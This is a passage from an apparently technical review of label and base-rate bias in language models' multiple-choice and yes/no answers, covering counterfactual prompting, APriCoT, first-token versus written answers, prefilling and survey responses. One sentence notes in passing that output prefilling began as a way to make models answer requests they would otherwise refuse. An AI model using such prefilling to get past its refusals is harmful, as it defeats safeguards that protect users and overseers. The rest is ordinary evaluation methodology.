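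The probabilities the model assigns to the four options could distinguish between these accounts. If reasoning locks in an early favourite, the gap between that option and the other three should widen. If reasoning blurs the content, the four probabilities should move closer together while C keeps a constant lead. Moore and colleagues would also need to compare the model's letter choices on each question with and without reasoning. Their published comparison records whether each answer was right, but not which letter the model chose.

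A researcher could also test where the preference for C enters. The model may write reasoning that favours whichever option is at C, or it may reason fairly and still favour C when it answers the query. To separate these cases, the researcher could take reasoning texts that don't mention any letters, reorder the options, and repeat the queries. The bias was in the reasoning if the model's choice follows the option's content to its new letter, but it arises at the query if the choice stays at C.

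### What APriCoT changed

APriCoT makes the model consider every option at similar length, including options it would otherwise ignore. Moore and colleagues base this on a theory by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in which reasoning works by moving between related concepts until it reaches the answer. If the question starts the reasoning in the wrong direction, the model may never reach the right concepts. APriCoT starts a separate line of reasoning from each option, so it doesn't depend on a single direction.

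It produced the highest accuracy of the three arms, 4.8 points above plain counterfactual prompting and 7.2 above ordinary chain of thought. It also kept more of the plain counterfactual arm's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than ordinary chain of thought did. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.4 points, so these differences are much larger than question sampling would produce.

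However, 42.79% is still low. Llama 3, the tested model's predecessor, scored 57.4% with plain cloze prompts in the June study. These are different models, but the gap suggests that APriCoT recovered only part of the drop in score that counterfactual queries cause.

Moore and colleagues say that the base rates still explain 35% of the variance in APriCoT's choices. This may describe a very small bias, because r² doesn't depend on how much variance there is. In MMLU, the average share of correct answers rises from 23.1% for A to 27.0% for D. The r² between these shares and the invented base rates above is 0.04, but moving 2% of the choices from A to C raises it to 0.38. An arm that matches the answer key this closely could therefore have an r² near 0.35 and almost no label bias.

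Moore and colleagues compared APriCoT with an ideal model using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired values differ consistently in one direction. For each subject, they paired the correlation between base rates and the model's choices with the correlation between base rates and the correct answers. The test statistic T, which is higher when the two sets of correlations are more alike, was 15 for ordinary chain of thought. For APriCoT, it was 512 in the text and 521 in a figure caption. They conclude that APriCoT is much closer to the answer key.

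That conclusion is right as a comparison of the two methods. But if there were no true difference, T for 57 pairs would average about 827, with a standard deviation of about 126. The observed value of 512 is 2.5 standard deviations lower, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Taken at face value, this means APriCoT's correlations still differ from the answer key's. The p-value is probably too small, though, because the subjects share the same four base rates and so aren't independent.

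The study doesn't show which part of APriCoT helped. APriCoT differs from ordinary chain of thought in that it names an option before the reasoning begins, uses each reasoning text to evaluate only that option, and generates four times as many texts. Two more experimental conditions would separate the effects of these changes. One would use 40 ordinary reasoning texts per question, and the other would use APriCoT's texts but query all four options after each one.

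### Why did the matching format forecast worse?

The cloze base rates come from a prompt that ends just before a letter, while the counterfactual choices depend on the probability of "Yes". One would expect base rates measured with "Yes" on empty prompts to forecast these choices better. They did much worse, with an r² of 0.11 for the plain counterfactual arm, 0.0008 with chain of thought and 0.12 for APriCoT. (These are the base rates that the paper calls "cloze BRP", almost certainly by mistake.)

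One possible reason is that the empty counterfactual prompts measured almost nothing. All the options have the same content, so no choice can be "most correct", and "Yes" may be about equally unlikely after every letter. The ranking would then depend on tiny differences, including rounding errors. The paper doesn't report the counterfactual base rates, so readers can't check how much they varied.

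That would explain the weak correlations but not the negative ones. Bayes' rule suggests a cause for those. What follows is a conjecture, not a claim made by Moore and colleagues. For a letter a in the query,

P(Yes | a) = P(a, Yes) / P(a).

Here P(a) is the probability that the query names the letter a, given everything before it. P(a, Yes) is the joint probability that the query names a and that the reply is "Yes". (The formula leaves out the words between the letter and the reply, which are the same for every option and should have about the same probability.)

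Suppose the joint probability is the same for every letter. Then the more likely a letter is to appear in the query, the less likely "Yes" is to follow it. For example, if P(A) is 0.4, P(C) is 0.1 and both joint probabilities are 0.04, "Yes" has a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.4 after C. The counterfactual choice is therefore C, the letter with the lower base rate.

A model could learn such a pattern from ordinary text. Suppose people discussing multiple-choice questions ask about choice A four times as often as about choice C, perhaps because they start at the top of the list, but A and C are correct equally often. A question about A would then be a quarter as likely to get the reply "Yes" as a question about C. A model that reproduced these frequencies would favour C on counterfactual prompts because A is the more common letter.

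The joint probability doesn't have to be completely flat. If it is proportional to P(a) raised to some power λ, then

P(Yes | a) ∝ P(a)^(λ − 1).

When λ is 1, the letter's base rate has no effect, which is what counterfactual prompting is supposed to achieve. When λ is above 1, common letters have an advantage, and when it is below 1, they have a disadvantage. Different values of λ could therefore produce the positive relationship in GPT-2 and the negative one in Llama 3.1. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the formula can't predict the sign of the relationship until someone has measured λ.

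The weak correlations for counterfactual base rates count against the simple version of this idea. If the joint probability were flat on empty prompts too, the counterfactual base rates would rank the letters in the opposite order to the cloze base rates, and so would correlate strongly and positively with the model's choices. The conjecture can hold only if the empty prompts distort the probability of "Yes", for example because four identical options make the query senseless. Another gap is that the cloze base rates measure how likely a letter is after "the correct answer is choice", whereas the conjecture concerns how likely it is after "do you believe choice", and the two could rank the letters differently.

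A researcher can test the conjecture without generating new text. For each real question, with the options shuffled, she records the probability of each letter where it appears in the query, and then the probability of "Yes" after that letter. She regresses the log probability of "Yes" on the log probability of the letter, with a term for the correct answer. A slope near −1 would mean that the joint probability is flat, while a slope near 0 would mean that the letter's probability is unrelated to the reversal.

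She should also measure the probability of "No". If "Yes" and "No" are both less likely after A than after C, by the same proportion, the letter affects how likely the model is to give a yes-or-no reply but not the ratio between the two replies. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" would then remove the bias.

APriCoT queries the model about each option after a text that begins by evaluating that option. After a text about choice C, for example, "C" is probably by far the most likely letter in the query, so P(a) should be close to 1 for every option. If the conjecture is right, the label bias should then mostly disappear, and APriCoT's even spread of choices is consistent with that. This is weak support, because Moore and colleagues predicted the same result for a different reason. The conjecture also predicts that mentioning a letter just before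 its query, without any reasoning about the option, would have much the same effect.

### Models trained to reason

Llama 3.1 8B writes reasoning only when a prompt asks for it. Since late 2024, developers have also released models trained to reason at length before answering, and these may write far more than 100 tokens. The results for Llama 3.1 may not apply to them, and the effect could go in either direction.

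Reasoning before answering doesn't always reduce guessing. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, tested chain of thought on the kinds of tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse. On three of the tasks, strong models also became much less accurate. In the largest drop, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o. The two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The study measured accuracy, not label bias, but when a model loses track of the answer, its preference for a particular letter can decide more of its choices.

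Where reasoning does improve accuracy, the model guesses less often, so its choices will look less biased even if its underlying preference stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the letter shares could mistake this for a weaker preference.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) uses a design that can separate these changes. It compares the decisions of people and language models with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and it explains the differences with four fitted parameters: choice bias, memory, strategy and what the paper calls occlusion awareness. Because choice bias has its own parameter, an improvement in strategy doesn't automatically count as a reduction in bias. With reasoning, the models' strategies for drawing conclusions became more like those of people. The models also gathered evidence more like people do, though a difference remained.

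A researcher can make the same separation for answer letters with an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that both conditions use the same weights. She shuffles the option texts, asks every question in both conditions, and compares the letters the model chooses when it is wrong. The questions must be hard enough that the model still gets many wrong with reasoning switched on.

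She also has to decide what a base rate means for such a model. She can measure it with reasoning switched off, as for any other model, or let the model reason about the empty question first. If it reasons first, the model will often pick a letter, perhaps after observing that all the options are the same. That letter then has a next-token probability close to 1, and the other three are close to 0. She can learn almost nothing about the base rates from a single run, so she has to generate many texts for each ordering of the labels and average over them. With 100 texts for each of the 24 orderings, she needs 2,400 reasoning texts instead of 24 short prompts, and cloze base rates lose most of the compute advantage that made them attractive.

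## When the model writes its answer out

Moore and colleagues never compared base rates with a model's written answers, even after chain of thought. Those answers are all that a chatbot's user sees. To forecast them from an empty prompt, the base rates have to predict the label probabilities on real questions, and those probabilities have to match what the model writes.

The second step often holds automatically. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model always writes its most probable token, so if "C" is more probable than every other token, the reply begins with "C". *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning with fables, notes that the first written token and the label probabilities give identical results at this setting.

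Under greedy decoding, the written answer can differ from the most probable label only if the most probable token is not a label, the label has another meaning, or the model changes its answer later in the reply. At higher temperatures, the model can also write a less probable label by chance.

### Mismatch rates in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two answers differ in six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. To classify replies to the OpinionQA questions, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model on most of them. The fine-tuned model identified the stated option in 99% of the remaining replies, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

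On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 13.3% for Llama 2 70B to 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up two months later, added Google's Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8% on MMLU. In both papers, the MMLU prompt included an instruction to give only a single letter.

The table shows the MMLU results in percent. The last column is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in either paper.

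| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token | Agreement when the first-token choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 74–86 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 78–89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 | 71–84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 69–84 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 41–64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 21–56 |
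| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 19–45 |

The last column matters because base rates mainly affect the questions a model can't answer, while overall agreement also includes the many questions that both methods get right.

The ranges come from simple bounds. Let d be the mismatch rate, f and t the accuracies of the first-token choice and the written answer, and x the fraction of questions that both get right. Then x can't exceed the lower accuracy. Every question that only one of them gets right is a mismatch, so f + t − 2x can't exceed d. The agreement on questions that the first-token choice gets wrong is

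(1 − d − x) / (1 − f).

Mixtral's first-token choice and written answer agree on 91% of all questions, but on at most 86% of the questions where the first-token choice is wrong. For Llama 2 7B, the lower bound on agreement is below the 25% expected from two unrelated random choices.

The mismatch rate also caps the error from using a perfect forecast of first-token choices to predict each letter's share of written answers. A letter's share can't differ between the two by more than the mismatch rate. If the rate is 9%, a letter that takes 30% of first-token choices could take anywhere from 21% to 39% of written answers. The mismatches may cancel out, but the rate alone doesn't guarantee it.

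### A preference for C that the text did not share

Wang and colleagues found one case where the first-token probabilities showed a strong letter preference that was mostly absent from the written answers. They gave Llama 2 70B an opinion question preceded by a format example, which contained the placeholders "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and the line "Answer: C". The first-token method selected C about 85% of the time with this prompt, while the written answers were spread much more evenly. When the prompt had no example and instructed the model to start with a single letter, the first-token method selected C 32.1% of the time.

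An empty prompt containing the same example would probably give C a very high base rate, which would predict the first-token choices well but the written answers poorly. The example did still affect the written answers. When Wang and colleagues changed it to "Answer: A/B/C", the written answers shifted towards A and B, as did the first-token choices.

*Look at the Text* tested sensitivity to option order more systematically. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always chooses the same content. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 for first-token choices and 0.68 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, it was 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B, which usually began its replies with a letter, had an entropy of 0.52 for both.

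They also used Zheng and colleagues' method to remove each model's label prior from the first-token probabilities. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the models whose probabilities and written answers differed most, the written answers still showed less label bias than the corrected probabilities, so the correction didn't recover them. It did help with Mistral 7B, whose probabilities already matched its written answers fairly well.

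Part of the mismatch comes from reading the probabilities at the wrong token. Llama 2 began every reply with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also read the probabilities at Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. The resulting choices were slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers.

### Refusals can look like consistency

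A first-token method that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D always returns a letter, even if the model would refuse to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions. Wang and colleagues included the survey's own "Refused" option in their first-token comparison, but a model can also refuse in its own words. Refusals caused a considerable part of the mismatch between first-token and written answers, though many mismatches had other causes.

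Refusals also occurred on MMLU, where Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the subject Moral Scenarios, about 6% of the benchmark. Its written answers scored zero on that subject, although its first-token probabilities still produced an accuracy score.

These refusals complicate the finding that written answers are less biased. Label bias is measured by the spread in accuracy across the four labels. If a model refuses every question, its accuracy is zero for every label, so the spread is zero too. Its entropy is also zero if it refuses under every ordering of the options. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness is therefore consistent refusal. Gemma 7B is better evidence because it rarely answered outside the listed options, and its text was still much more consistent than its first-token choices.

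A test of base rates needs a separate category for refusals. If a researcher drops them, the remaining questions may differ between the two formats in their mix of subjects and difficulty. Counting them as wrong answers may lead her to mistake a safety policy for a lack of knowledge.

### Starting the reply for the model

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways the first token can mislead. In first-token misalignment, the model's most probable token isn't a label, like the "I" in "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, the token matches a label but isn't used as one, like the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A researcher who compares only the probabilities of the four labels can't detect either problem.

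The proposed remedy, output prefilling, places the opening words of an answer at the start of the model's turn. The model then continues from "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " as if it had written those words itself. Adding an instruction to the user's turn instead, with "Please answer only with" and the list of options, gave smaller and less reliable accuracy gains.

Cappelletti and colleagues let eight tuned models choose their first token from the whole vocabulary and counted how often that token was a valid label. These are the percentages on MMLU.

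| Model | No prefilling | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8 | 89.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1 | 55.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 |

Prefilling nearly solved the problem for three models, but Phi-4 still began with something other than a label on most questions. On Social IQa, a test of social reasoning, prefilling lowered Ministral 8B's share of valid first tokens from 94.3% to 71.5%.

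The closing words of a cloze prompt work like a prefilled opening if they are in the model's turn, but if they are in the user's turn, the model may start a new sentence instead of completing the one in the prompt. A report of base rates for a tuned model should specify where the user's turn ends, because moving that point can change the probability of every label.

To detect misinterpretation, Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid label and divided the count by the percentage of valid first tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this ratio fell from 4.38 to 0.05 with prefilling. The measure is indirect, since a model that always wrote "A possible" would have a low ratio even though it was using "A" as an article.

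Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, uses a more direct method in a study of how models choose random numbers. He multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops right after it, so that the "1" in "17" doesn't count as the answer 1. The same method works for labels:

P(answer is a) = P(a) × P(the answer ends | a).

Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" with a probability of 0.5 but stops there only 20% of the time, and starts with "C" with a probability of 0.3 and stops there 90% of the time. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.27, so C is more likely. For letters, the researcher would also have to count endings such as a full stop or a closing bracket. Ansari checked his calculation against 5,000 replies from one small model. The calculated share of valid answers for the most common number was 57.9%, and the actual share was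 58.7%.

Prefilled first-token choices were about as accurate as written answers on most of the benchmarks Cappelletti and colleagues tested. Written answers classified by Llama 3.1 70B were more accurate on MathQA and the harder ARC science questions, probably because the model being tested could work through the problem before choosing.

But two methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Mistral 7B v0.2 had accuracies of 53.6% and 53.2% with the two methods in 2024. Methods with those scores could disagree on anywhere from 0.4% to 93.2% of questions, and these two disagreed on 10.2%. Cappelletti and colleagues compared accuracies, so their results don't show how often a prefilled choice matches what the model would have written freely.

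Prefilling also changes the reply. It began as a way to make models answer requests they would normally refuse, so it may produce an answer letter where the model would otherwise have refused. In that case, the probabilities match the text of a reply the user would not have received without prefilling.

### Newer models

In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most probable label matched the model's greedy written answer in every case where the researchers could extract an answer from the text. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on questions about 240 passages, giving the models only a short note about each passage. With no mismatches in 240 questions, the true mismatch rate for similar questions is probably below about 1.3%, though that limit would be slightly higher if some replies had no extractable answer.

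The method failed in the same models when the prompt changed. Guo and colleagues showed a model the note and the multiple-choice question, and asked how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models usually followed that instruction first. For Qwen3 4B, the most probable token was a letter in 118 of 120 cases, and the five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

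Rescaling those five probabilities still produced a forecast, but it was no better than chance. Averaged over the three models, it ranked correct readers above incorrect ones 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. Prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised this to 62%. Deleting the instruction from the quoted question stopped all three models from starting their replies with a letter.

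Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers and treating a median below one half as a warning. But a low total doesn't always make the ranking worthless. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU. Comparing just those two probabilities still ranked the models' correct answers above their incorrect ones 66% of the time.

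Both results bear on Moore and colleagues' August template, which left the four labels with very little probability. The ranking of the labels may contain information, but their low total probability is a reason to test the template with the closing words in the model's turn. The model's written replies are also worth reading, because a tuned model given the word QUESTION and four identical choices may well reply that the question is missing, leaving no written choice for the base rate to describe.

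Other recent evidence still favours written answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten open-weight models to simulate people's answers to political surveys. They reversed the options and showed them with and without letters, then measured how consistently each method gave the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.32 with first-token probabilities after an added answer prefix, and 0.76 with classification of their free text. First-token methods also produced more invalid answers, especially in models that reasoned first.

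Researchers therefore shouldn't apply the 2024 mismatch rates to current models, or Qwen3's perfect agreement to other prompts, since that agreement comes from one model family and one kind of question. To measure the mismatch rate, they need to generate one reply for each question they have already scored.

### What a model knows and what it writes

Linguists, by contrast, have argued that direct probabilities are more trustworthy than prompted answers. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. For example, a researcher can test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or by quoting the phrase and asking the model which word is most likely to come next.

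The direct method generally did as well as prompting or better, and the two agreed less the further the prompt was from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule of language even if it answers a question about that rule incorrectly.

Hu and Levy's results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because "probability" refers to different things in the two debates. Hu and Levy's direct method measures the probability of the words under study. When they ask a model to choose sentence 1 or sentence 2, they classify the result as prompting, even though they read it from the probabilities of "1" and "2". By their definition, a letter chosen on an MMLU question is also a prompted answer. Their results therefore don't favour label probabilities over written text.

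Later studies support keeping the two kinds of measurement separate. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that sentence probabilities distinguished plausible from implausible events more reliably than direct questions did. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found that a model's prompted answers predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

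In larger models, prompting can be more accurate than comparing sentence probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, gave 17 tuned models pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis, such as "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book", with a context that made one of them correct. Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better was considerably more accurate, at up to 95.3%.

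Pasternak thinks this happens because chatbots seldom add emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely as output, whereas in a forced choice the model only has to read the emphasis. When he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, accuracy fell more for sentence probabilities than for forced choice. He compares sentence probabilities to language production and prompting to comprehension, and recommends using both methods.

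His forced-choice scoring also removes label bias. He presents each pair in both orders, then sums the log probabilities of the correct labels and, separately, those of the incorrect labels. The correct sentence is A in one order and B in the other, so each sum contains one A and one B. If a label's base rate adds a constant to its log probability, both sums contain the same two constants, so the base rates don't affect the comparison and can't help predict its result.

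The choice of measure therefore depends on the researcher's question. Sentence probabilities can show that a model has learned something that doesn't appear in its answers. Written answers show what a user will read, including refusals. Label probabilities are a convenient substitute for written answers when the two agree, which a researcher can check on a sample.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

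Wang and colleagues tested only tuned models, so we can't tell from their mismatch rates what tuning changed. Ansari's study is more relevant because a request for a random number gives the model no reason to prefer any answer, so the resulting probabilities are base rates for numbers.

Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, and the tuned version had less even probabilities in every pair. The change was extreme for Gemma 3 4B with the numbers 1 to 30. In the base version, 13.5% of the probability would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. In the tuned version, 96.6% would have to move, and the highest possible figure is 96.7%. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer: ", the model gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

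Tuning didn't push all the models towards the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Base rates measured on the base version are therefore a poor substitute for measurements on the tuned one. (The two versions also had different prompts: the base models saw two worked examples, and the tuned models saw a chat prompt with a prefilled answer.)

When more of the probability is on the top answer, greedy and sampled replies should agree more often, because sampling picks other answers less often. But if one letter has nearly all the probability on an empty prompt, forecasting from the base rates just means predicting that letter.

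Concentration can also hide a right answer that had substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines questions where a model gave at least 20% probability to the right answer but began its reply with a wrong token. In tuned models, the average probability of that wrong token increased with model size. In base models, it stayed near 0.30, from 0.26 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.33 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The text of a large tuned model therefore gives less indication that the right answer was also likely.

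In longer replies, the first token may reflect style more than content. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems by forcing each to start with one of its 20 most probable tokens. The base version solved 70.0% of the problems when it started with the most probable token and 55.3% when it started with the twentieth. The tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one opening token, but its accuracy hardly depended on which of the 20 it used.

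Tuning may also change the effect of the label list. Ren and Wang (2026) found in *Automatic or Controlled?* that base models were more likely to predict a word that had appeared earlier, however much text came in between. In most tuned models, this effect faded with distance. A base-rate prompt lists every label before asking for one, so a tuned version might favour the last labels in the list more than its base version does. This is a guess, because Ren and Wang tested ordinary words over longer distances, but comparing the two versions' position biases on the same 24 prompts would test it.

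Another complication is that some models reason before answering by default. When Ansari gave the smallest Qwen3 model his prompt in its standard chat format, it assigned a probability of 0.99965 to starting with the marker that opens its reasoning, leaving almost no chance that a bare number would come first. He therefore switched reasoning off for all his Qwen3 measurements, and he warns that the results may not carry over to the default mode, which many users would see.

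## Answers that are words: yes or no, survey options and open tasks

A letter such as "C" means nothing apart from the option beside it, so a high base rate for "C" is a bias. The base rate of a word is harder to interpret. If a model gives "yes" a high probability on a questionnaire item with no content, "yes" may be a common reply in its training text, or the model may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. With longer answers, a high base rate can also reflect knowledge. A model that sees only "What element is most common among" will probably favour "hydrogen" because hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, and correcting for that base rate would remove useful information.

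A general preference for the word "yes" also matters more in ordinary yes-or-no questions. "Yes" competes with "no" there, so the preference fully affects the choice, whereas it cancels out in counterfactual prompts.

### Asking each question both ways

A researcher can separate a habit of saying yes from a stable view by asking about each statement and about its negation.

1. Put a filler in place of the statement and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no", adding up the versions with capitals and leading spaces. Use the wording of both the plain and the negated question, and name the two permitted answers in both orders.
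2. Ask about each real statement and its negation in separate conversations.
3. Record the two answers as a pair.

Suppose a model says yes to 70% of the statements and to 60% of their negations. A model with consistent views would have percentages that add up to 100, and these add up to 130. The odds of yes are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the statements and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the negations. If habit and view each multiply the odds, the habit (h) raises both, while the view (v) raises one and lowers the other:

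h × v = 2.33 and h / v = 1.5, so h = √(2.33 × 1.5) = 1.87 and v = √(2.33 / 1.5) = 1.25.

Odds of 1.25 correspond to 55%, so without the habit the model would agree with the statements only slightly more often than not. Odds of 1.87 correspond to 65%, which should be the base rate of "yes" on the empty prompts if base rates carry over at full strength. A base rate of 50% would not reflect the habit at all, and one of 90% would exaggerate it.

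These averages can't show whether the model has a stable view on any particular statement, because very different pairs of answers could produce the same 70% and 60%.

| Answer to statement, answer to negation | Most consistent | Unrelated answers | Least consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| No, yes | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Yes, yes | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| No, no | 0% | 12% | 30% |
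| Consistent pairs | 70% | 46% | 10% |

Unrelated answers would still produce consistent pairs 46% of the time, so the researcher should compare the observed percentage with 46%, not zero. She should also test paraphrases of the statements, because a view that disappears when a statement is reworded isn't stable. For a questionnaire on violence, this design would show whether a high score comes from agreement with violent statements or from a tendency to agree with any statement.

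### Negations that do more than negate

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) ran the largest recent test of yes-or-no habits in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short logical questions. For example, they told the models that Savir must be at the party, then asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. They also asked each question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...", and switched off reasoning where they could.

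Only nine models scored above 50% both on questions whose correct answer was yes and on questions whose correct answer was no. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, but it answered yes to almost everything, and its accuracy was 84 percentage points higher when yes was correct. This gap was 28 points for Qwen3 8B and −39 points for Qwen3 14B, which leaned towards no. As with the GPT-3 models that Holtzman and colleagues tested, results from one size of a model don't reliably predict results from another.

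Strong models' apparent preference for "no" may partly reflect sound logic. In one example, the premise is that Savir might be at the party. The benchmark's correct answer is "no" to whether it is true that he will probably be there, and "yes" to whether this is false. But "might" leaves the probability open, so a careful reader could answer "no" to both. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 87% of the plain questions about invalid inferences and 25% of the negated ones, which is consistent with it often reasoning this way. Gemma 4 31B got practically every question right when the wording was "valid to conclude" or "invalid to conclude", where the expected answers are beyond dispute, but only 85% to 88% with "true", "correct" and "probable". A pair of "no" answers can therefore mean that the statement is undecided, so it isn't always evidence of a habit of answering "no".

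The wording of the negation mattered even more. Hasan and colleagues compared questions negated with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...", "invalid") to questions negated with "not" ("Is it not correct that...", "not valid"). Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Gemma 4 12B said yes to 9.9% of the prefix questions and 75.6% of the "not" questions. "Is it not correct that" can sound like an invitation to agree, so the models may have answered a different question from the one intended.

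The study didn't measure base rates on empty prompts, but its results would be a good way to test whether they predict a model's answers. A researcher could measure the base rate of "yes" in each of the 29 models and correlate it with the model's lean towards yes. A correlation across 29 unrelated models would be significant at 0.37, while a correlation across four answer letters would have to reach 0.95. Many of the 29 models belong to the same families, so their threshold would be higher than 0.37.

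### A bias towards "no" that depends on the baseline

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that models tend to answer no in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. He gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. In the neutral version of each question, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked either whether the model agreed that the first option was right or whether it disagreed.

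When the question was "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", all five models answered "No" more often than they had chosen "Void" in the neutral version. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five again answered "No" more often than they had chosen "Void". Braun concludes that the models favour the word "No". But answering "No" to the second question means that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with how often the model chose "Valid". All five models answered "No" to the second question less often than they had chosen "Valid".

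The table adds up the yes answers from his published counts. A consistent model would average 50%.

| Model | First option, neutral version | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Average yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 59.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.0% | 75.3% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 92.1% | 65.0% |
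| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Four of the models lean towards yes, and GPT-4o shows almost no lean. All five chose the first option less often once the question no longer listed both options. Since the neutral version usually named the same option first, a preference for the first option could explain this. Models may also misread "disagree", and Braun tested only one wording of each version. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

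### What remains of a survey answer

Survey questions have no answer key, so the prior could determine nearly all of a model's answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey. They labelled the options with letters, took each letter's next-token probability and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one.

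With the options in their usual order, each model's answers were about equally spread out whatever the question. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, and most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the models' probabilities hardly reflected this difference. All the models showed a bias related to the letter A, strongest in the small models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options. If a model gives option A 80% of the probability regardless of content, "male" gets 80% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, so its average is 50%. For the base models, the averages were close to uniform on every question, so nearly all the earlier differences between these models came from the options' letters and positions.

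Tuned models varied more between questions, but their averages were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the human populations most, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. If a model's answers are nearly uniform, it will seem to represent the opinions of whichever group is most evenly divided.

Under these conditions, letter base rates could forecast a base model's survey answers well, because so little else affects them. The study doesn't test that forecast, since it estimated the A-bias from real questions, but its results suggest where the bias comes from in small models. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, which begins English sentences even more often than A does, the small models favoured I. With labels whose frequencies are more similar, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common,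 but position bias grew.

### Shifts with the wording

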